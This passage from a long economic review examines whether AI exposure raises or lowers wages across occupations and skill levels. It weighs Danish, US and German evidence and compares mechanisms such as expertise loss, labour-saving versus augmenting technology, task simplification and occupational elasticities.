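The average effect on earnings is close to zero, and the researchers can rule out effects larger than 2 percent. They find no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, among daily users, or among people who say that chatbots make them much more productive. The abstract of an earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, adds that the result holds in early-career jobs and in occupations with flexible pay, so rigid wage agreements are unlikely to explain it.

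A comparison of users and non-users cannot detect an effect that changes both groups' pay equally. If chatbots made journalism cheaper and every journalist's pay fell by 5 percent, this study would find no effect, but a study comparing occupations by exposure might find one. The Danish result is therefore compatible with a fall in pay across exposed occupations. It is better evidence against the idea that using a chatbot soon raises a worker's pay. The records also end before the much more capable systems of 2025 and 2026.

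Chatbot users who changed occupation tended to move to better-paid ones, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found too few of these users to change the average. People who move to better-paid occupations usually earn more with or without a chatbot, so the 12-point difference does not measure the effect of AI.

### Does the skill pattern reverse?

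Davis finds that the link depends on an occupation's experience premium, the gap in pay between its experienced and entry-level workers. The premium is less than 10 percent for fast-food cooks and ticket agents and more than 100 percent for lawyers and credit analysts. Davis adds an interaction between exposure and this premium to the regression. One standard deviation more exposure then goes with the following change in yearly wage growth:

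| Experience premium | Change in percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Zero | −0.28 |
| 40 percent (the median) | −0.05 |
| 90th percentile of occupations | +0.20 |

These estimates lie on a straight line that crosses zero at a premium of about 49 percent, so the estimated link is negative in more than half of the occupations. Only the first estimate is clearly different from zero, and it describes a case at the edge of the data, because even cooks gain something from experience. At a premium of 10 percent, the line gives −0.22, which adds up to about 0.7 percent less pay over three years.

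In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) examine separately how much extra pay goes with a year of school and with a year of work experience, and whether either amount changed after ChatGPT's release. They use 655,919 observations from a US household survey between 2018 and June 2026 and compare the quarter of occupations with the highest Felten scores with the quarter with the lowest.

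Workers in exposed occupations had earned about 7.5 percent more for each extra year of schooling, and this premium fell by 0.55 percentage points relative to the premium in unexposed occupations. For someone with four more years of education than a colleague in the same occupation, the pay advantage shrinks from about 30 to 28 percent (in logarithms).

The pattern is different for experience. The extra pay for one more year of work rose by 0.26 percentage points for people three years into their careers and fell by 0.12 points for people 25 years in. The change follows a straight line between these values and reaches zero at 18 years. Added up year by year, these changes mean that a worker with 18 years of experience gained about 2.8 percent relative to a beginner in the same exposed occupation. The gain is smaller for workers with more experience than that, and disappears at about 36 years.

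So the answer depends on what "skill" means:

| Study | Measure of skill | Result for the less skilled | Result for the more skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | Experience premium of the occupation | Slower wage growth | Perhaps faster |
| Edlich and Slok | Earlier pay of the occupation | Largest loss | No clear loss |
| Azar and colleagues | Rank in the firm | Largest loss | No clear loss |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | Years of schooling | Gained on the more educated | Lost ground |
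| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | Years of experience | Beginners lost ground | Mid-career workers gained on them |

The first three results reverse the German pattern, in which the estimated slope was highest in unskilled jobs. The schooling result is in the same direction as the German one. Schooling may also be the measure closest to the German skill scale, because that scale is mostly about the training a job requires. But the schooling result compares people within an occupation, while the German scale compares occupations.

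A junior software developer has little experience and a low rank, but her job may well be at the highest level of the German scale. If pay fell for junior developers and rose for senior ones, the German scale would put both in one group and might show no change. These studies therefore cannot establish that the pattern by required skill has reversed since 2019, but they do suggest that experience now matters in a way that the German levels would not show.

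### What else changed after 2020?

In the United States, pay rose quickly for the lowest-paid workers after the pandemic, when employers struggled to find staff, and this narrowed pay gaps. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) cites work by David Autor and co-authors suggesting that, within about three years, the change could reverse a third of the rise in US wage inequality over the previous four decades.

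Many of the workers who gained, such as cooks and cleaners, have little exposure to AI, so their pay rises make exposed jobs look worse by comparison. This effect is strongest among low-paid jobs, which could help explain why Edlich and Slok find the largest loss there and why Davis finds a negative link in jobs where experience adds little to pay.

It could also affect the results for junior positions, because Azar and colleagues count cleaning and security firms as knowledge-intensive services. They partly address this by comparing only positions within the same detailed occupation and year, which makes the overall fall in starting pay larger. Cleaners' pay rises can't explain that result. But the result depends on small differences in the mix of jobs within an occupation, and on Revelio's estimates of what those jobs pay.

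Timing also matters when inflation is high, because pay adjusts faster in some jobs than in others. A restaurant may raise hourly pay as soon as it can't find a cook, while an insurance company may review salaries once a year. Pay in exposed office jobs would then fall behind for a while and catch up later. The loss in the official data shrank from 6.7 percent in 2024 to 4.9 percent in 2025, which fits this explanation, but the loss in starting pay kept growing.

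A change in how the US household survey records high pay could make educated workers' wages appear to grow faster than they did. The survey used to record weekly pay above $2,884.61 as exactly that amount. In April 2023, it began recording the average pay of the top earners instead. About 11.5 percent of observations in highly exposed occupations are above the old limit, compared with 0.7 percent in the least exposed ones. If the new value were $4,500, average recorded pay in highly exposed occupations would rise by about 5 percent relative to the least exposed ones, even if no one got a raise.

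Levy Yeyati and colleagues avoid this by treating such pay only as "at least" a certain amount throughout. When they also apply one artificial limit to all years, the change in the return to schooling is −0.53 instead of −0.55. They cite a 2026 working paper by Absawy that finds a rising pay advantage for education in the same survey, and suggest the treatment of high pay is one reason for the difference.

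### When employers stop hiring beginners

When employers take on fewer low-paid beginners, average pay in exposed occupations rises even if nobody gets a raise. This could produce part of Davis's pattern, if wage growth there means growth in an occupation's average pay. Losing beginners raises the average most where the experience premium is high, because beginners there earn much less than everyone else. Suppose that one standard deviation more exposure lowers the share of beginners from 10 to 9 percent over three years. Average pay would then grow by about 0.15 percentage points more a year with a premium of 80 percent, and no faster with no premium. This 0.15-point difference is about a third of the difference between the top and bottom rows of Davis's results.

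An average can also hide losses. If average pay in an exposed occupation stays flat for three years, perhaps no one's pay changed, or perhaps experienced workers gained 2 percent while new starters accepted 10 percent less. Pay may also not have fallen for anyone in the occupation, while some graduates who would once have joined it now work in cafés, and their lower earnings count towards the average for café staff instead. Danish workers who moved to better-paid occupations also no longer count towards the average of the occupation they left.

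Tracking individual workers solves only part of this problem, because someone who graduated in 2024 has no 2022 wage to compare with. A worker-level study would therefore also miss the young people whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues find missing from exposed jobs. Researchers would have to compare whole graduating classes, including people who never entered the occupation they trained for.

### The gap in the German evidence

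German researchers have not yet settled whether the earlier pattern continued. The German study of local demand for AI skills uses data up to 2023. *Figure of the Month*, a summary from the Vienna research institute IHS, notes that this period largely predates tools such as ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* says Europe has no equivalent of the Apollo study.

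A new German study would cover a period with much more AI use than the old one did. *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026) reports on a survey of about 15,000 establishments. In the second half of 2025, 24 percent of them used generative AI and another 9 percent planned to. In 2019, only about 6 percent of German firms used any AI.

Such a study would face the same problem with low pay as the American ones. According to Particle.news' *Germany Wages Rise 5.5% as Gender Pay Gap Narrows in Q2*, hourly pay in the year to the second quarter of 2025 rose 13 percent for workers without vocational qualifications, 8 percent for those with vocational training and 5.8 percent for graduates. Average pay rose 5.5 percent, less than in any of the three groups. Either the workforce shifted towards lower-paid workers or the figures cover different periods. If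 pay did rise fastest for the least qualified, a simple comparison would make it look as if AI had held back wages in graduates' jobs, many of which are exposed to chatbots.

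## Why might the same exposure raise pay in some jobs and lower it in others?

Pay can move in opposite directions in two jobs with the same exposure score, depending on which tasks AI could do and which would be left to the worker. Economists have proposed several mechanisms, and each implies a different pattern across the four German skill levels. Their papers don't use those levels, so the predictions below are inferences. The slopes to explain are about 1.6 percentage points in unskilled jobs and 0.2 points in skilled ones, and neither is clearly different from zero.

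### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that pay rises when technology takes over a job's less expert tasks and falls when it takes over the expert ones. Expertise here means the training or know-how a task requires. They assume that an expert can do everything a less expert worker can, but not the reverse, and that each worker must do every task in the job that machines don't.

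The hardest remaining task then determines who can hold the job. If a machine takes over that task, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. If the machine takes over the easy tasks instead, workers spend more time on the hard ones and produce more, but no more people qualify, so pay rises.

Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements, and they were left with the problem-solving and decisions that need training. Inventory clerks used to compile inventories and compute prices, and they were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing goods.

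| United States | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Jobs in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Change in jobs | −32% | +175% |
| Real hourly pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |
| Change in pay | +39% | −13% |

Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned 46 percent more. Average pay across all US workers rose by about 25 percent over the same period. Compared with that average, accounting clerks gained only about 10 percent, while inventory clerks lost about 30 percent.

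Two occupations are too few to establish a theory, and Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason for the fall in accounting jobs: each clerk became so productive that firms needed fewer clerks. They therefore test the theory on 303 US occupations. They treat a task as more expert if its description uses words that are rare outside one field, and they compare official task lists from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks disappeared and which were new.

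Holding the number of tasks constant, Autor and Thompson find that a rise of one standard deviation in a job's expertise went with about 18 percent higher pay, with a standard error of about 5 points. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5 percent fewer jobs. More tasks went with both higher pay and more jobs. This supports their distinction between tasks and expertise, in which more tasks raise the demand for workers and more expertise limits the supply.

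Changes in expertise alone explain only about 4 percent of the differences in wage growth between occupations. The estimates also cannot clearly separate pay rises for people who stay in a job from changes in who does it. The word-based measure of expertise works badly for managers, because vague phrases such as "improve efficiency" in their task descriptions make their work appear inexpert.

In the formal version of the theory, machines take over the least expert tasks first, then progressively more expert ones. Pay in a job rises while machines take over its easier tasks, drops suddenly when they take over the last expert task, and then slowly recovers. So the same technology can raise a job's pay for years before lowering it.

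This implies that, among the German levels, the slope is lowest where AI has only just become able to do a job's hardest tasks. If AI in the 2010s could do the hardest parts of some jobs learned through an apprenticeship, the slope would be negative in skilled jobs and positive in more demanding ones. It would be about zero in unskilled jobs, because in this model workers move freely between jobs that need no expertise, which keeps pay in those jobs equal.

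### Knowledge that people can write down

Technology does not always take over the easiest tasks first. Older software took over tasks that rely on codified knowledge, meaning rules and procedures that someone can write down. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words, such as a nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse.

Knowledge can be codified yet hard to learn, or tacit yet widely held. Tax law is written down but takes years to master, while almost anyone can tidy a cluttered room, though hardly anyone could write complete instructions for it. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, used GPT-4 to classify the tasks of US occupations by whether they are routine, which roughly means codifiable, and by how much prior experience they need. GPT-4 labelled 62 percent of tasks as routine and 61 percent as needing little experience.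 The two groups overlap a lot, but nearly a fifth of the routine tasks need substantial experience, and about 30 percent of the non-routine ones need little.

Combined with this distinction, the expertise theory predicts that automating codified knowledge will lower pay where that knowledge was the scarce part of the job, as it was for inventory clerks, and raise pay where the remaining tacit knowledge is scarce.

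The German scale is a poor test of this explanation because it measures the formal training a job requires, not experience. Unskilled jobs require little scarce knowledge, whether codified or tacit, so the link between exposure and wage growth should be near zero. University-level jobs require a lot of codified knowledge but often a lot of tacit knowledge too, so the link could be positive or negative. A clearer prediction is that beginners lose ground to experienced colleagues in the same occupation. The Dallas Fed's estimates for the years since ChatGPT are consistent with this prediction, because they show a negative link between exposure and wage growth where experience adds little to pay.

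### Technology that saves labour or augments it

Kogan and colleagues use their division of tasks into routine and non-routine to separate labour-saving technology from labour-augmenting technology. They compare the text of the most novel and influential 10 percent of patents with each occupation's tasks. A patent counts as labour-saving for an occupation if it resembles the routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting if it resembles the non-routine ones. The same patent can be both, as with a process for copying DNA that is labour-augmenting for biochemists but labour-saving for laboratory technicians.

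They then link exposure to the social security earnings of individual Americans, with about 2.8 million yearly observations from 1981 to 2016. The table compares a highly exposed worker or group (at the 90th percentile) with a typical one (at the median):

| | Labour-saving | Labour-augmenting |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay of the occupation within an industry, over ten years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Earnings of people already in the job, over five years | −2.2% to −2.9% | −1.0% to −1.7% |
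| Earnings of new entrants, relative to similar workers already there | No clear change | +2.4% to +4.1% |

Labour-augmenting technology raised total pay in an occupation, mostly because employment grew, but workers already in the occupation lost earnings. Kogan and colleagues suggest that these workers had skills suited to the older technology, while newcomers were more likely to have the skills the new technology required.

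The losses from labour-augmenting technology fit this explanation. They were close to zero for workers aged 25 to 35 and clearly larger for older ones. Workers who earned less than the median for their occupation and industry lost almost nothing, while the top 5 percent lost 4.6 percent. Graduates lost about half a percentage point more than other workers. By contrast, the losses from labour-saving technology were about the same across age, pay and education levels. More than half of that loss came from people who changed employer and took a large pay cut.

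The evidence on labour-augmenting technology is the weaker of the two. To rule out patents that respond to the labour market, Kogan and colleagues predict exposure from earlier inventions in other fields. The loss for existing workers is then about the same size, but it is no longer statistically significant in the strictest version. The sample of entrants is small, and people choose which jobs to enter. All the estimates measure exposed workers' earnings relative to those of other workers. New technology raised earnings across the industries that developed it, so some exposed workers may not have lost overall.

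Labour-saving exposure was highest in middle-paid occupations, while labour-augmenting exposure rose with pay. If AI followed the same pattern, the relationship between exposure and wage growth would be most negative in skilled jobs. At higher skill levels it would be slightly negative, mainly because of older and well-paid workers. The German wage study follows people who already had a job in 2012, so it would miss most of the gains for newcomers.

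### Workers with different strengths

People in one occupation can also be good at different parts of it. Freund and Mann (2025) study how automation changes pay by shifting the importance of tasks within an occupation. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2025) briefly describes their framework, which includes a way to estimate how productive different workers are at each task. Because workers differ in this way, automating one task can raise average pay while lowering it for some workers.

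An invented example shows how. Two office workers each spend half their time on paperwork and half with customers, and their pay equals the value of what they produce per hour:

| | Paperwork | Customers | Pay before | Pay after paperwork is automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | €28 | €16 | €22 | €16 |
| Ben | €16 | €32 | €24 | €32 |
| Average | | | €23 | €24 |

Average pay rises by €1, but Anna loses €6 an hour.

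Anna and Ben have the same occupation, exposure score and required skill, so this mechanism does not predict how average pay growth changes with exposure at any of the four skill levels. It predicts that pay growth varies more among workers in exposed jobs than among those in unexposed ones, which a comparison of averages cannot detect.

Althoff and Reichardt build a larger model in which workers have five skills (manual, social, mathematical, technical and verbal), learn on the job and can change occupation. They estimate it from a long-running survey of Americans who were young in 1979. In the model, AI can do a task by itself, make people faster at it, or simplify it so that people with less skill can do it. They use language models to judge which tasks AI could change in each way.

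In the 2025 version, generative AI eventually raises average wages by 24 percent. The bottom half of the wage distribution gains more than 40 percent, while the top gains almost nothing. Simplification causes all of this narrowing in wage inequality, because it lets less skilled workers compete for jobs previously closed to them. Pay falls for architects, engineers and executives. Occupations where pay falls typically gain jobs, as inventory clerks did. In a 2026 version by Althoff and Reichardt, AI still narrows inequality, whether it advances slowly or quickly, but the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers, makes the effect smaller.

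These are long-run predictions, and they depend on language models' assessments of what AI can do. The researchers estimate that about 8 percent of the predicted changes in occupations' shares of total pay had appeared by mid-2025. Much of the early US evidence on pay shows the opposite pattern, with beginners and low-paid workers doing worst. The model could still be right, since people need time to move into the jobs that AI opens up, but this evidence is a reason not to rely on the 40 percent figure.

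If AI simplifies skilled work, the link between exposure and wage growth would be most positive in unskilled jobs and zero or negative in highly complex ones. The German data could show this pattern even if AI does nothing to unskilled work itself. For example, a gardening helper and a trained gardener may well have the same American exposure score. If AI simplified the gardener's work, some helpers could move up to doing it. The German study would count their higher pay as wage growth in an exposed unskilled job, while competition from them would hold down the gardeners' pay.

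### Three elasticities

Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, leave aside which tasks a machine does and ask how firms, customers and workers respond when it improves. Their model covers the whole economy, so a change in one occupation affects pay in the others. Three elasticities determine what happens to an occupation's pay:

- **Substitution (σ, sigma)** measures how easily machines replace workers. If σ is 3, making machines 1 percent cheaper relative to workers raises the ratio of machines to workers by 3 percent.
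- **Demand (ψ, psi)** measures how customers respond to price. If ψ is 1.34, a 1 percent lower price raises sales of the occupation's output by 1.34 percent.
- **Mobility (κ, kappa)** measures how readily workers change occupation. If κ is 2.9, a 1 percent rise in one occupation's pay relative to another's raises its relative number of workers by 2.9 percent.

In the simplest version, with one group of workers and the same σ in every occupation, the result is

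change in relative pay = (σ − ψ) / (κ + σ − 1) × change in relative unit cost

All changes are in logarithms. Unit cost is the cost of producing one unit of the occupation's output, and better machines lower it, so the last term is negative. Relative pay falls if σ is larger than ψ, because firms replace workers faster than sales grow, and rises if ψ is larger, because sales then grow faster. Mobility makes the change smaller without affecting its sign, because workers leave jobs where pay is falling and enter those where it is rising.

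Suppose better machines cut an occupation's unit cost by 0.10 in logarithms, or about 10 percent, relative to other occupations. With ψ at 1.34 and κ at 2.9, the two cases are:

- **Machines replace workers easily (σ = 3).** The change in relative pay is (3 − 1.34) / (2.9 + 3 − 1) × (−0.10) = −0.034, a fall of about 3.4 percent.
- **Machines mostly help workers (σ = 0.9).** The change is (0.9 − 1.34) / (2.9 + 0.9 − 1) × (−0.10) = +0.016, a rise of about 1.6 percent.

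The mobility figure of 2.9 is Carpena and Galle's estimate for workers older than 46. They estimate 4.7 for workers under 33, though both estimates are imprecise. Using 4.7 would reduce the fall in the first case to about 2.5 percent. Nobody has yet estimated σ for language models, so the researchers choose a range of 0.9 to 3 based on older technology and early evidence about AI. They place each occupation within that range according to how often people delegate whole tasks to Claude.

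With these values, language models raise real wages in all nine broad US occupations, from 3.5 percent for scientific technicians to 4.8 percent for mechanics and transport workers. The gap is small even though the assumed change makes technicians about 10 percent more productive and mechanics less than 2 percent, because workers move between occupations and this spreads most of the effect. The average German slope of 2.3 percentage points per standard deviation is larger than this 1.3-point gap and has the opposite sign, at a time when few firms used AI. Unless German workers are much less mobile, this is another reason to doubt that AI caused the German slope.

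The model may also explain why studies of whole occupations often find no link. It predicts how pay changes for a fixed amount of ability. When pay falls in an occupation, the workers least suited to it tend to leave, which raises the average ability of those who stay. In the model, the effects of changing pay and changing average ability cancel exactly among similar workers in related occupations, so average pay changes equally in all of those occupations. Only a study that follows people who stay in the same job would find the difference.

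At each German skill level, the sign of the slope depends on whether σ or ψ is larger, which the theory alone doesn't determine. The theory does suggest that slopes should be steeper, whether positive or negative, where workers are less mobile. Mobility is probably lower in skilled jobs, since a trained electrician can't easily become a nurse, while a helper can switch fields within weeks. A slope near zero in skilled jobs would mean that substitution and demand happened to cancel out.

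### Which mechanisms fit the German pattern?

The table gives the slope that each mechanism most naturally predicts and another sign researchers could look for in exposed jobs. It leaves out the three elasticities, which could fit almost any pattern if given suitable values.

| Mechanism | Unskilled | Skilled | Complex and highly complex | Other sign in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over the expert tasks of skilled jobs | About zero | Negative | Positive | More skilled jobs, with less-trained entrants |
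| AI replaces codified knowledge | About zero | Depends on experience | Depends on experience | Beginners fall behind |
| AI saves labour in the middle and augments it at the top | About zero | Most negative | Slightly negative | Fewer skilled jobs |
| AI shifts work between tasks | No clear slope | No clear slope | No clear slope | Pay growth varies more between workers |
| AI simplifies tasks | Positive | Lower | Zero or negative | Helpers move up to skilled jobs |

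Simplification fits best because it is the only mechanism here that clearly predicts a higher slope in unskilled jobs than at every other level. The expertise theory and labour-saving technology can explain why the slope is lower in skilled jobs than in unskilled ones, but not why it would be positive in unskilled jobs. However, if the control for starting pay raised all the slopes by a similar amount, these two explanations would fit about as well as simplification.

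Researchers could already use German social security records to distinguish between some of these explanations. They could count how many helpers in exposed fields moved up to skilled jobs, and check whether the number of exposed skilled jobs grew or shrank. If the number grew and more people entered these jobs without having finished an apprenticeship, simplification or a loss of expert tasks would be a more likely explanation than labour-saving technology. The records also contain workers' ages and earlier jobs, so researchers could compare beginners with experienced workers in the same occupation.

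Webb's method scores every task before averaging, so researchers could calculate one exposure score for a job's expert tasks and another for the rest. If Autor and Thompson are right, pay should grow more slowly where the expert tasks are more exposed and faster where the other tasks are. Estimating the elasticities would also require data on prices and output, which pay records don't contain.

None of the mechanisms explains the timing well, because more than half of the slope in unskilled jobs appeared within one year, before many helpers could have moved up.
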